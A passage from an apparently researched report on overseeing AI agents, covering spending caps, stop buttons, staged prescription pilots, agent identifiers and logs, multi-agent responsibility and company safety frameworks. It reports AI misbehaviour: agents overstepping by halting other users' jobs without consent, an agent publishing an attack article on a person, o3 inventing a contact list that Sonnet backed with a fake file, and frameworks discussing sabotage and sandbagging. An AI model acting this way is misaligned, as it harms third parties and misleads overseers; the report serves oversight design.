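If the company will not wait, it could check a random sample of orders as the agent places them. If each order has a 5% chance of being checked, the chance that all 40 go unchecked is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the company has about an 87% chance of checking at least one. But the first check may come late. The chance that the first ten orders all go unchecked is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and by then the agent has spent €49,000.

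| Share of orders checked | Chance of checking at least one of 40 | Chance that the first four all escape | Chance that the first ten all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 81% | 60% |
| 10% | 99% | 66% | 35% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 41% | 11% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 6% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the reviewer is awake, acts at once and recognises the fraud. If reviewers recognised only 40% of the bad orders they looked at, close to the success rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a 5% sample would have a 55% chance of exposing the fraud during the night. Sampling is a poor way to stop a loss that builds up in hours, though it is a good way to measure how often an agent goes wrong over a month.

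A daily cap of €20,000 does that better. Four orders of €4,900 come to €19,600, and the payment system blocks the fifth because it would bring the total to €24,500. This works even if nobody recognises the fraud or is on duty. To have a 90% chance of checking at least one of those first four orders, the company would have to review about 44% of all orders.

The cap limits only the loss per day. If it resets every midnight and nobody asks why the agent reached it, the fraudster collects €19,600 a day and has the full €196,000 after ten days. So reaching the cap should also alert someone, and the agent should not resume until that person has looked at the orders. The cap must apply to the combined spending of all accounts and all copies of the agent, or two copies could spend twice as much. Somebody also has to be available to raise the cap on a day when the factory really needs €30,000 of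 parts.

Spending caps also work only for harm that someone can count in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. In its first month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. When a later version ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A cap on purchases would have limited the stock at risk, but preventing those losses would have required a separate rule on prices. No spending cap would have affected the article that MJ Rathbun published about Scott Shambaugh.

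### Stopping and undoing

A stop button does not always cover what the other limits leave out. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who suspects that one ordering agent is misbehaving would then have to halt customer service too, and might well hesitate.

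Even a precise stop button prevents harm only if someone is watching, understands what the agent is doing and expects the harm before it happens. If the ordering agent spreads its 40 orders over eight hours, it places one every 12 minutes, and much of the money has been spent by the time the pattern looks suspicious. If MJ Rathbun's owner's account is true, the owner had no reason to stop the agent until the article was public.

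The company can set conditions in advance for the software to stop the agent automatically, such as three orders in an hour to a supplier the company has never used. This lets people make the decision earlier and more calmly, but somebody still has to think of the condition. Stopping the agent halfway through a job can also cause damage. For instance, if the agent has paid for parts but not yet recorded the purchase, the next shift may order them again.

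Once harm has happened, the remaining hope is to undo it, which requires a safe earlier state to return to. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists effects outside the agent as a separate problem for long tasks, because restoring the agent's own state does not reverse them. The parts company could restore its order database to the previous evening, but the fraudulent supplier would still have the money, and the company would have lost its record of where the money went. Similarly, deleting a sent message does not make the recipient forget it.

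A company can sometimes delay an agent's actions so that there is time to cancel them. It could hold payments to new suppliers for 24 hours, or keep outgoing messages in a queue for ten minutes. A payment or message cancelled during that time is never sent. The delay helps only if someone reviews what is being held before it ends.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

Instead of choosing one level of supervision for good, a company or regulator can begin strictly and relax as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, the pilot has three stages:

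- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or one that the system has escalated.

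The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These patient numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one patient in 33 suffered a serious adverse event, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. If 500 patients had none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 170. That may be tolerable for acne treatment, which the company says it chose partly because the risk is low, but 500 patients would be too few for a drug with dangerous interactions.

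Utah has asked for more evidence in a pilot with another company, Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before renewals are issued, and the AI's decisions must match theirs in over 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with over 99% agreement required. After that, random samples are reviewed each month.

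Introducing such pilots in stages has not settled whether they should run at all. In January 2026 a third company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions under a similar scheme. In April Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend it (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the state's reply (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

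In Doctronic's first five months of results, its AI generally agreed with physicians. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. Utah has begun an independent review, which seems essential if an AI is to be given more freedom because it agrees with physicians.

The parts company could copy the design by approving the first 100 orders, reviewing the next 400 within a week and sampling the rest. This would expose an agent that regularly orders the wrong part. It would do much less against the fraudulent supplier, who could wait until the 3,000th order to send the email, when the company is reviewing only a sample. A staged trial tests an agent only under the conditions that occur during the trial. If the company later changes the model, the first 500 orders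 are evidence about the old one. The company should therefore keep the spending cap in place at every stage.

### The person named as overseer

Many of these arrangements name someone as responsible for supervising the AI, but critics doubt that these people are actually in charge. Drug Topics (2026) reports, for example, that in the later phases of Doctronic's pilot the AI will decide on renewals by itself, while a Doctronic physician will still be named on the prescription as the prescriber. The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems. An injured patient will therefore have someone to seek compensation from, but the named physician will have made no decision about that patient.

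Critics argue that the person who approves an agent's actions mainly absorbs blame. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Claude Code's new default, cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms to support the claim that oversight often shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm". Dissanayake and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from their experiment, that users who give final approval may keep formal responsibility without understanding the work well enough to exercise it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reacts.

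Unless a named person is in charge of an agent, everyone can assume that someone else is checking it. A named person has a reason to insist on a cap and a usable stop button, and outsiders know whom to contact, which Shambaugh did not. Supervision also involves more than approving actions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of supervision: setting controls in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Someone who sets the controls can be in charge of an agent without reading each of its 600 daily actions.

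So the dispute depends largely on what powers come with the title. A person accountable for a whole deployment can decide what the agent may do, who may loosen its limits and when to withdraw it. At Amazon, such a person could have refused to give Kiro an engineer's full permissions without a colleague's approval. But the title does not give anyone the time or skill to catch a hidden error. If the business built the agent on someone else's platform, the accountable person also cannot inspect the underlying model, as Staufer and colleagues point out. When several agents share a task, that person may not be able to tell which of them caused the harm.

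Utah's contract with Nolla Health puts the main duty on the company rather than an individual. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Holding the company responsible makes more sense than blaming a reviewing physician, because the company can change the system or switch it off.

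The law also requires human overseers in some cases, for example in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, but an employer could easily pick the wrong one. Suppose the parts company had a night clerk approve each order, and the clerk clicked through all 40. The clerk would be the obvious person to blame, even though each order was within the limit and looked ordinary, and the clerk had no power to change the limit. The head of purchasing had that power, and had let the agent run without a daily cap.

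## Identifying agents and tracing harm among several of them

An outsider may know nothing about the agent that harmed them, whereas the parts company can at least find its own head of purchasing. To hold anyone responsible, the outsider or an investigator has to establish that an agent acted, which agent it was, who it was working for, who gave it permission, and why it acted as it did. Scott Shambaugh knew only the agent's name, MJ Rathbun, until its owner came forward anonymously, and he still cannot be sure whose idea the article was. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not know for days whose model had attacked it.

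Four kinds of record can help:

| Record | What it contains | Who keeps it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A statement that the actor is an AI | Nobody, unless the recipient saves it | Anyone who deals with the agent |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted and who answers for it | The deployer, or a registry | The deployer and the services that ask for it |
| Credential | What the agent may do, on whose authority and until when | The service that issues it | The issuer and the services the agent uses |
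| Log | What the agent read and did, in order | Each company, for its own systems | That company, and others by agreement or court order |

### Disclosure and identifiers

Disclosure is the simplest of the four, yet most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. A label would show only whether an agent acted, and even that unreliably, because people can pose as agents and agents can pass for people. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the agent logs in with the customer's password.

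A name is not enough to identify an agent, as Shambaugh found. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and linking it to a named person who is accountable for it. If the parts company runs five copies of its ordering agent, an investigator could not tell from a product identifier which copy caused the harm. An identifier for the underlying model would be even less useful. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between several companies' models, so a model identifier would have pointed to different companies at different times.

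Some agents exist for only a few minutes, so it is unclear how long an agent's identity should last. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. Either could work for an investigator, as long as the record of who owned the agent is kept after the agent is gone.

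### Credentials

A credential shows what an agent may do. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a person approves a request for access, and a server issues a piece of data called a token. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks it and allows only the actions the token covers. The ordering agent's token might cover orders of up to €5,000 on behalf of the purchasing department until six in the morning.

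Many people instead give the agent their own password or a permanent key. NIST objects that sharing a password destroys accountability, because the supplier's records would show an employee placing the order. A permanent key works for whoever holds it, so nobody can tell from the key who used it, and people often leave such keys in unprotected files. Tokens that expire quickly and work only for their rightful holder solve much of this problem. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

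Credentials become harder to manage when agents give each other work. Suppose the parts company has one agent that reads suppliers' emails and another that places orders. The email reader cannot spend money, but it can ask the ordering agent to. If the ordering agent treats every request from a fellow agent as authorised, the email reader can in effect spend money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the permission each time one agent passes work to another, and checking it again before every sensitive action.

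None of this would have exposed the fraudulent supplier. All 40 orders would have carried a valid token, because the company had allowed the agent to order parts.

### Logs

To find out why the agent placed those orders, an investigator needs a log that links each order to the company's instruction, the supplier's email, the agent's written reasoning and the token it used. Reid and colleagues also recommend recording what each agent inferred from a message, so that an investigator can find where a false belief began.

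A shared format makes it possible to combine logs from different companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points to OpenTelemetry, a software project that has published common conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. But a format is useful only if companies keep the logs and hand them over. Srinivasan writes that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, and that a deployer may not even know which other agents its own agent called on. Where logs exist, each company's logs usually cover only its own systems.

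Even a full log may not show why an agent acted. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match what it does next. What the agent read may therefore be better evidence than its explanation. An investigator with the saved inputs and the same version of the model could rerun the agent's work from that night several times with the supplier's email and several times without it. If the orders appeared only in the runs with the email, the email very probably caused them.

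### Where the standards stand

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. It consists largely of questions, such as how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorisation. The project would first cover agents within organisations, where there is more control over them. It might later cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so the first phase would not have helped Shambaugh.

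The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. NIST followed the paper with blog posts, including one on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But in mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still had a request for comments and no practical guide.

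Reid and colleagues consider existing identity standards mature enough for a company to identify its own agents, so it need not wait for that guide. Within a company, the gap is therefore mostly a failure to apply an existing rule, whereas no rule exists for identifying a stranger's agent on the open internet.

In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards for deploying agents securely, including checks on what agents do and tamper-proof logs of their actions. It also calls for deployers to keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. Gottheimer said the bill would help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind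 them".

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would press federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work, and federal civilian agencies would apply them in their own security programmes. The standards could still have wide effects, because a software vendor that builds proper logs for government customers may well sell the same product to everyone else. Several security companies and trade groups back the bill, but Axios notes that other AI bills have gained little traction in this Congress, which ends in January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

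An inventory also mainly helps the organisation that keeps it. The parts company could use it to see which agents are running on its network, but Axios's account of the bill mentions no right for an injured outsider to inspect it.

### Privacy, and agents nobody registers

Good records also create privacy risks. A log that can explain an order has to include the supplier's email, and a medical agent's log would have to include parts of the patient's record. Each log is another copy of sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse. A permanent identifier would also let websites combine their records of everything one person's agent does.

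One possible compromise is to give each agent an identifier that works like a number plate. Anyone could read it, but only a registry would hold the owner's name, and it would release the name only for a good reason. Shambaugh could then have filed a complaint and learned who was responsible without the owner's name becoming public. But somebody would have to run the registry and decide which complaints justify releasing a name, and a government in charge of it could use it to unmask critics.

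Registration also works only if people register their agents. Anyone can run an agent, and Reid and colleagues point out that people who use free software such as OpenClaw privately have no compliance department to satisfy. The fraudulent supplier would be unlikely to register. Websites could turn away agents without an identifier, but those agents could log in as people. To keep them out, websites would have to make every visitor prove that they are human, which would reduce privacy even for people who never use an agent.

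Registration would therefore work best for deployers who are willing to be identified. It would still help when honest companies' agents accidentally harm strangers, but it would do little about fraud.

### Three tiers of deployment

So far, the aim has been to trace harm to one agent and its owner. When several agents are involved, even a complete record may not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues sort such systems into three tiers by the rules that bind all their agents.

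Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can set each agent's permissions, require messages in a fixed format, log the whole chain, test the system as a whole and shut everything down. Tracing a mistake then depends mostly on good records. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Anyone reading the records can trace the error to o3, even though Sonnet's file made it persuasive.

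Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. A deployer controls its own agents and can negotiate over the rules, but it cannot inspect another company's agent or reverse a completed transaction alone. The agreed rules have to include shared identifiers, logs and a way to settle disputes.

Open environments have no common authority. A deployer can restrict what its own agent does, verify what it can about other agents and otherwise treat them as untrustworthy. Anything more requires voluntary standards or collective action.

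A company can move up a tier without noticing. The parts company may consider its ordering agent an internal tool that deals with human suppliers. Once a supplier starts using an agent to answer its email, the system includes an agent the parts company does not control. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies still rarely connected agents on purpose, but consumers' agents were starting to appear as users of companies' services.

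### When a team is less careful than one agent

Even when all the agents have the same owner, there is no guarantee that any of them will take responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders that each built one part of the program). All nine ran on the same Claude model.

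In one task, AI agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost limit.

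Teams mostly made worse choices for patients than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer therefore can't infer how safe a team will be from tests of the model alone, or from how a team did on another task.

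Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. An AI model read the sepsis transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. On average across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in those three respects. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

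Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a safety lead, meaning a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In the sepsis task, it brought teams back to the single agent's level or slightly above. In the news task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps will not be the same size in ordinary work, but the remedy takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

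It is hard to fault the coders, because each was told to build one part and deployers usually want them to stay within their assignments. But one company owned the team and could have appointed a safety lead, so an injured patient would know whom to hold responsible.

### When each agent has a different owner

Agents with different owners have no common manager to appoint a lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent acting for several users with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message each other. In both cases, the users share a resource that cannot satisfy everyone. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three companies. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

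| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

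In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. According to an AI model's review of the records, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so an agent can wrong one user and still improve the group's result.

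Among the personal assistants, timing mattered most. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, the request was sent to the agent that finalised them, but that agent received it before committing in only 47% to 67%. If someone missed a dose as a result, their own agent would have passed the request on, and the other agent could not have acted on a message it had not yet received. The platform, however, allowed agents to commit while messages were waiting. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that agents must read waiting messages before committing, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the rule. Whoever runs the platform can add that rule and can reasonably be blamed for leaving it out.

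### An outage with nobody at fault

Sometimes there is no such party. Imagine the parts company and two neighbours on an industrial estate each have an agent that charges their electric vans as cheaply as possible. Each site's contract allows it to draw 300 kilowatts. One night the price drops at two in the morning, and the three agents each start charging at 250 kilowatts. The rest of the estate is using 400 kilowatts, so the total reaches 1,150, which is more than the 1,000 the local transformer can carry. The power fails, and a cold store next door loses €30,000 worth of food.

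The three agents could have made the same choice without communicating. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents saw a shared record of an earlier success. In all 24 trials, every agent picked the same option. Agents built on the same model and reacting to the same price could easily do the same.

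The cold store's owner asks who was at fault. Each agent followed its instructions and stayed within its site's limit, and none could see the neighbours' plans. Each product would have passed a test on its own, since the total would have been 650 kilowatts with one site charging and 900 with two. The network operator had assumed that customers would not all reach their peak at the same moment, which is reasonable when people decide separately when to plug in. That assumption no longer fits, but it is hard to call the operator careless for relying on it before the first outage. After that outage, everyone involved would know of the danger, and doing nothing could well be negligent.

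Asking who caused the outage doesn't single anyone out either. A common test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular party's action. Removing any one of the three sites lowers the total to 900 kilowatts, which would have prevented the outage, so all three caused it. But if the other businesses on the estate had been using 550 kilowatts, the total would have been 1,300, and removing one site would still have left 1,050, enough to cause the outage. Under the same test, none of the three would have caused it, only because other businesses were using more power.

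Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, meaning harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Complete logs from all three companies would show what happened but would not reveal a mistake, because nobody made one.

Anita Srinivasan regards poor traceability as the central problem in cases with several agents. She gives the example of a chain in which one company's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here an agent chooses them while it works. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the work, and no person chose this combination of agents. Joint wrongdoers can share liability, but a court has to know what each contributed.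 She therefore proposes a mandatory log at every handoff, an identifier that connects each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The logs might well reveal a bad handoff in such a chain, but there was no handoff to record on the industrial estate, so only the liability rules could help there.

One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, but the estate had no coordinating agent. Another is to divide the loss, perhaps equally, so that each van owner owes €10,000. A third is to let the cold store claim the full €30,000 from any one of them, who could then seek contributions from the other two. But rules for dividing a loss normally apply to people who are already liable, and these owners took reasonable care, so a legislator would first have to make them liable without fault.

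Preventing the next outage would be cheaper. The network operator could cap combined charging on the estate at, say, 500 kilowatts and assign each site a time slot. The three companies would then be under federated governance, and an owner whose agent ignored its slot would be at fault in the ordinary way.

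## Company safety policies and what agent makers disclose

The companies that build an agent decide which dangers to test for and how much to publish. A buyer like the parts company has to rely on the model developer's safety framework and the agent provider's product documentation.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The model developer names abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. If it cannot provide them, it should pause development or release until it can.

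Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took this ideal from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and used it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* to judge the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, made the same promise but had not kept it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never made it.

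Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern autonomy:

- Sabotage: people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors.
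- Automated research: AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it dramatically accelerates AI progress.

Under Anthropic's definition of "dramatically", progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects such a year but has not yet seen one.

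OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, has a threshold for AI that improves AI. A model would reach it by helping to produce gains as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 five times as fast as in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI also tracks long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards. It commits to halting development when a model reaches the "Critical" level.

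Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers the acceleration of machine-learning research and "instrumental reasoning", which concerns a model's ability to plan in ways that could undermine human control. The company calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and does not say how much risk from such models it would accept.

Anthropic no longer ties its autonomy thresholds to a firm promise to pause. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Once AI automates research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour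 systematically and publish its findings. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a more demanding standard, under which a developer would make a strong argument that neither users, nor its own staff, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe.

### What the frameworks leave out

The parts company's loss of €196,000 is far too small to fall under any of these policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion is roughly half a million times that loss. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But a usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't address a loss that followed an ordinary request for parts.

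Frameworks also focus mostly on the model, but the ordering agent's behaviour depends on the tools, memory and permissions that the vendor and the parts company gave it. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is a partial exception, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access.

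A safety policy binds only a company that adopts one, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to its version history. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic publishes each change, and some have made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews.

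Other companies have been less open about it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI had released the model without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share test results.

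Some company safety commitments are becoming less voluntary. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the authorities one. But developers still write most of these commitments themselves, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

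### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
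| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging whether the benchmark is fair, because it shows that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Low marks are still unsurprising against the standard of nuclear power, which had decades to develop its methods.

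The best score for risk analysis was lower than the best score in any other category. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. Hardly any had a process for discovering kinds of danger they had not already listed. For agents, the most worrying result is the median score of 6% on safeguards against loss of control, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

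The scores measure what companies commit to in their published frameworks, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly, and one that set its thresholds far too high could score well. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

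Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its safety policy, from May 2025, and five versions have followed. The current version would probably score lower for replacing commitments with recommendations and higher for its rules on outside review.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

A company's assessment of its own models can depend on subjective judgement when a model is close to a safety threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

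Anthropic argued in that month's risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

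In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

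No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

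Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also made a broader estimate from internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock-market listing documents that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had reported, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the disclosure was about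 the direction of the company's research.

Acting on expectations makes sense because test scores can show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

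The practical consequences are also uncertain. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this same threshold. Anthropic met the threshold based on its expectations and says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, so the announcement alone may not require such a review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

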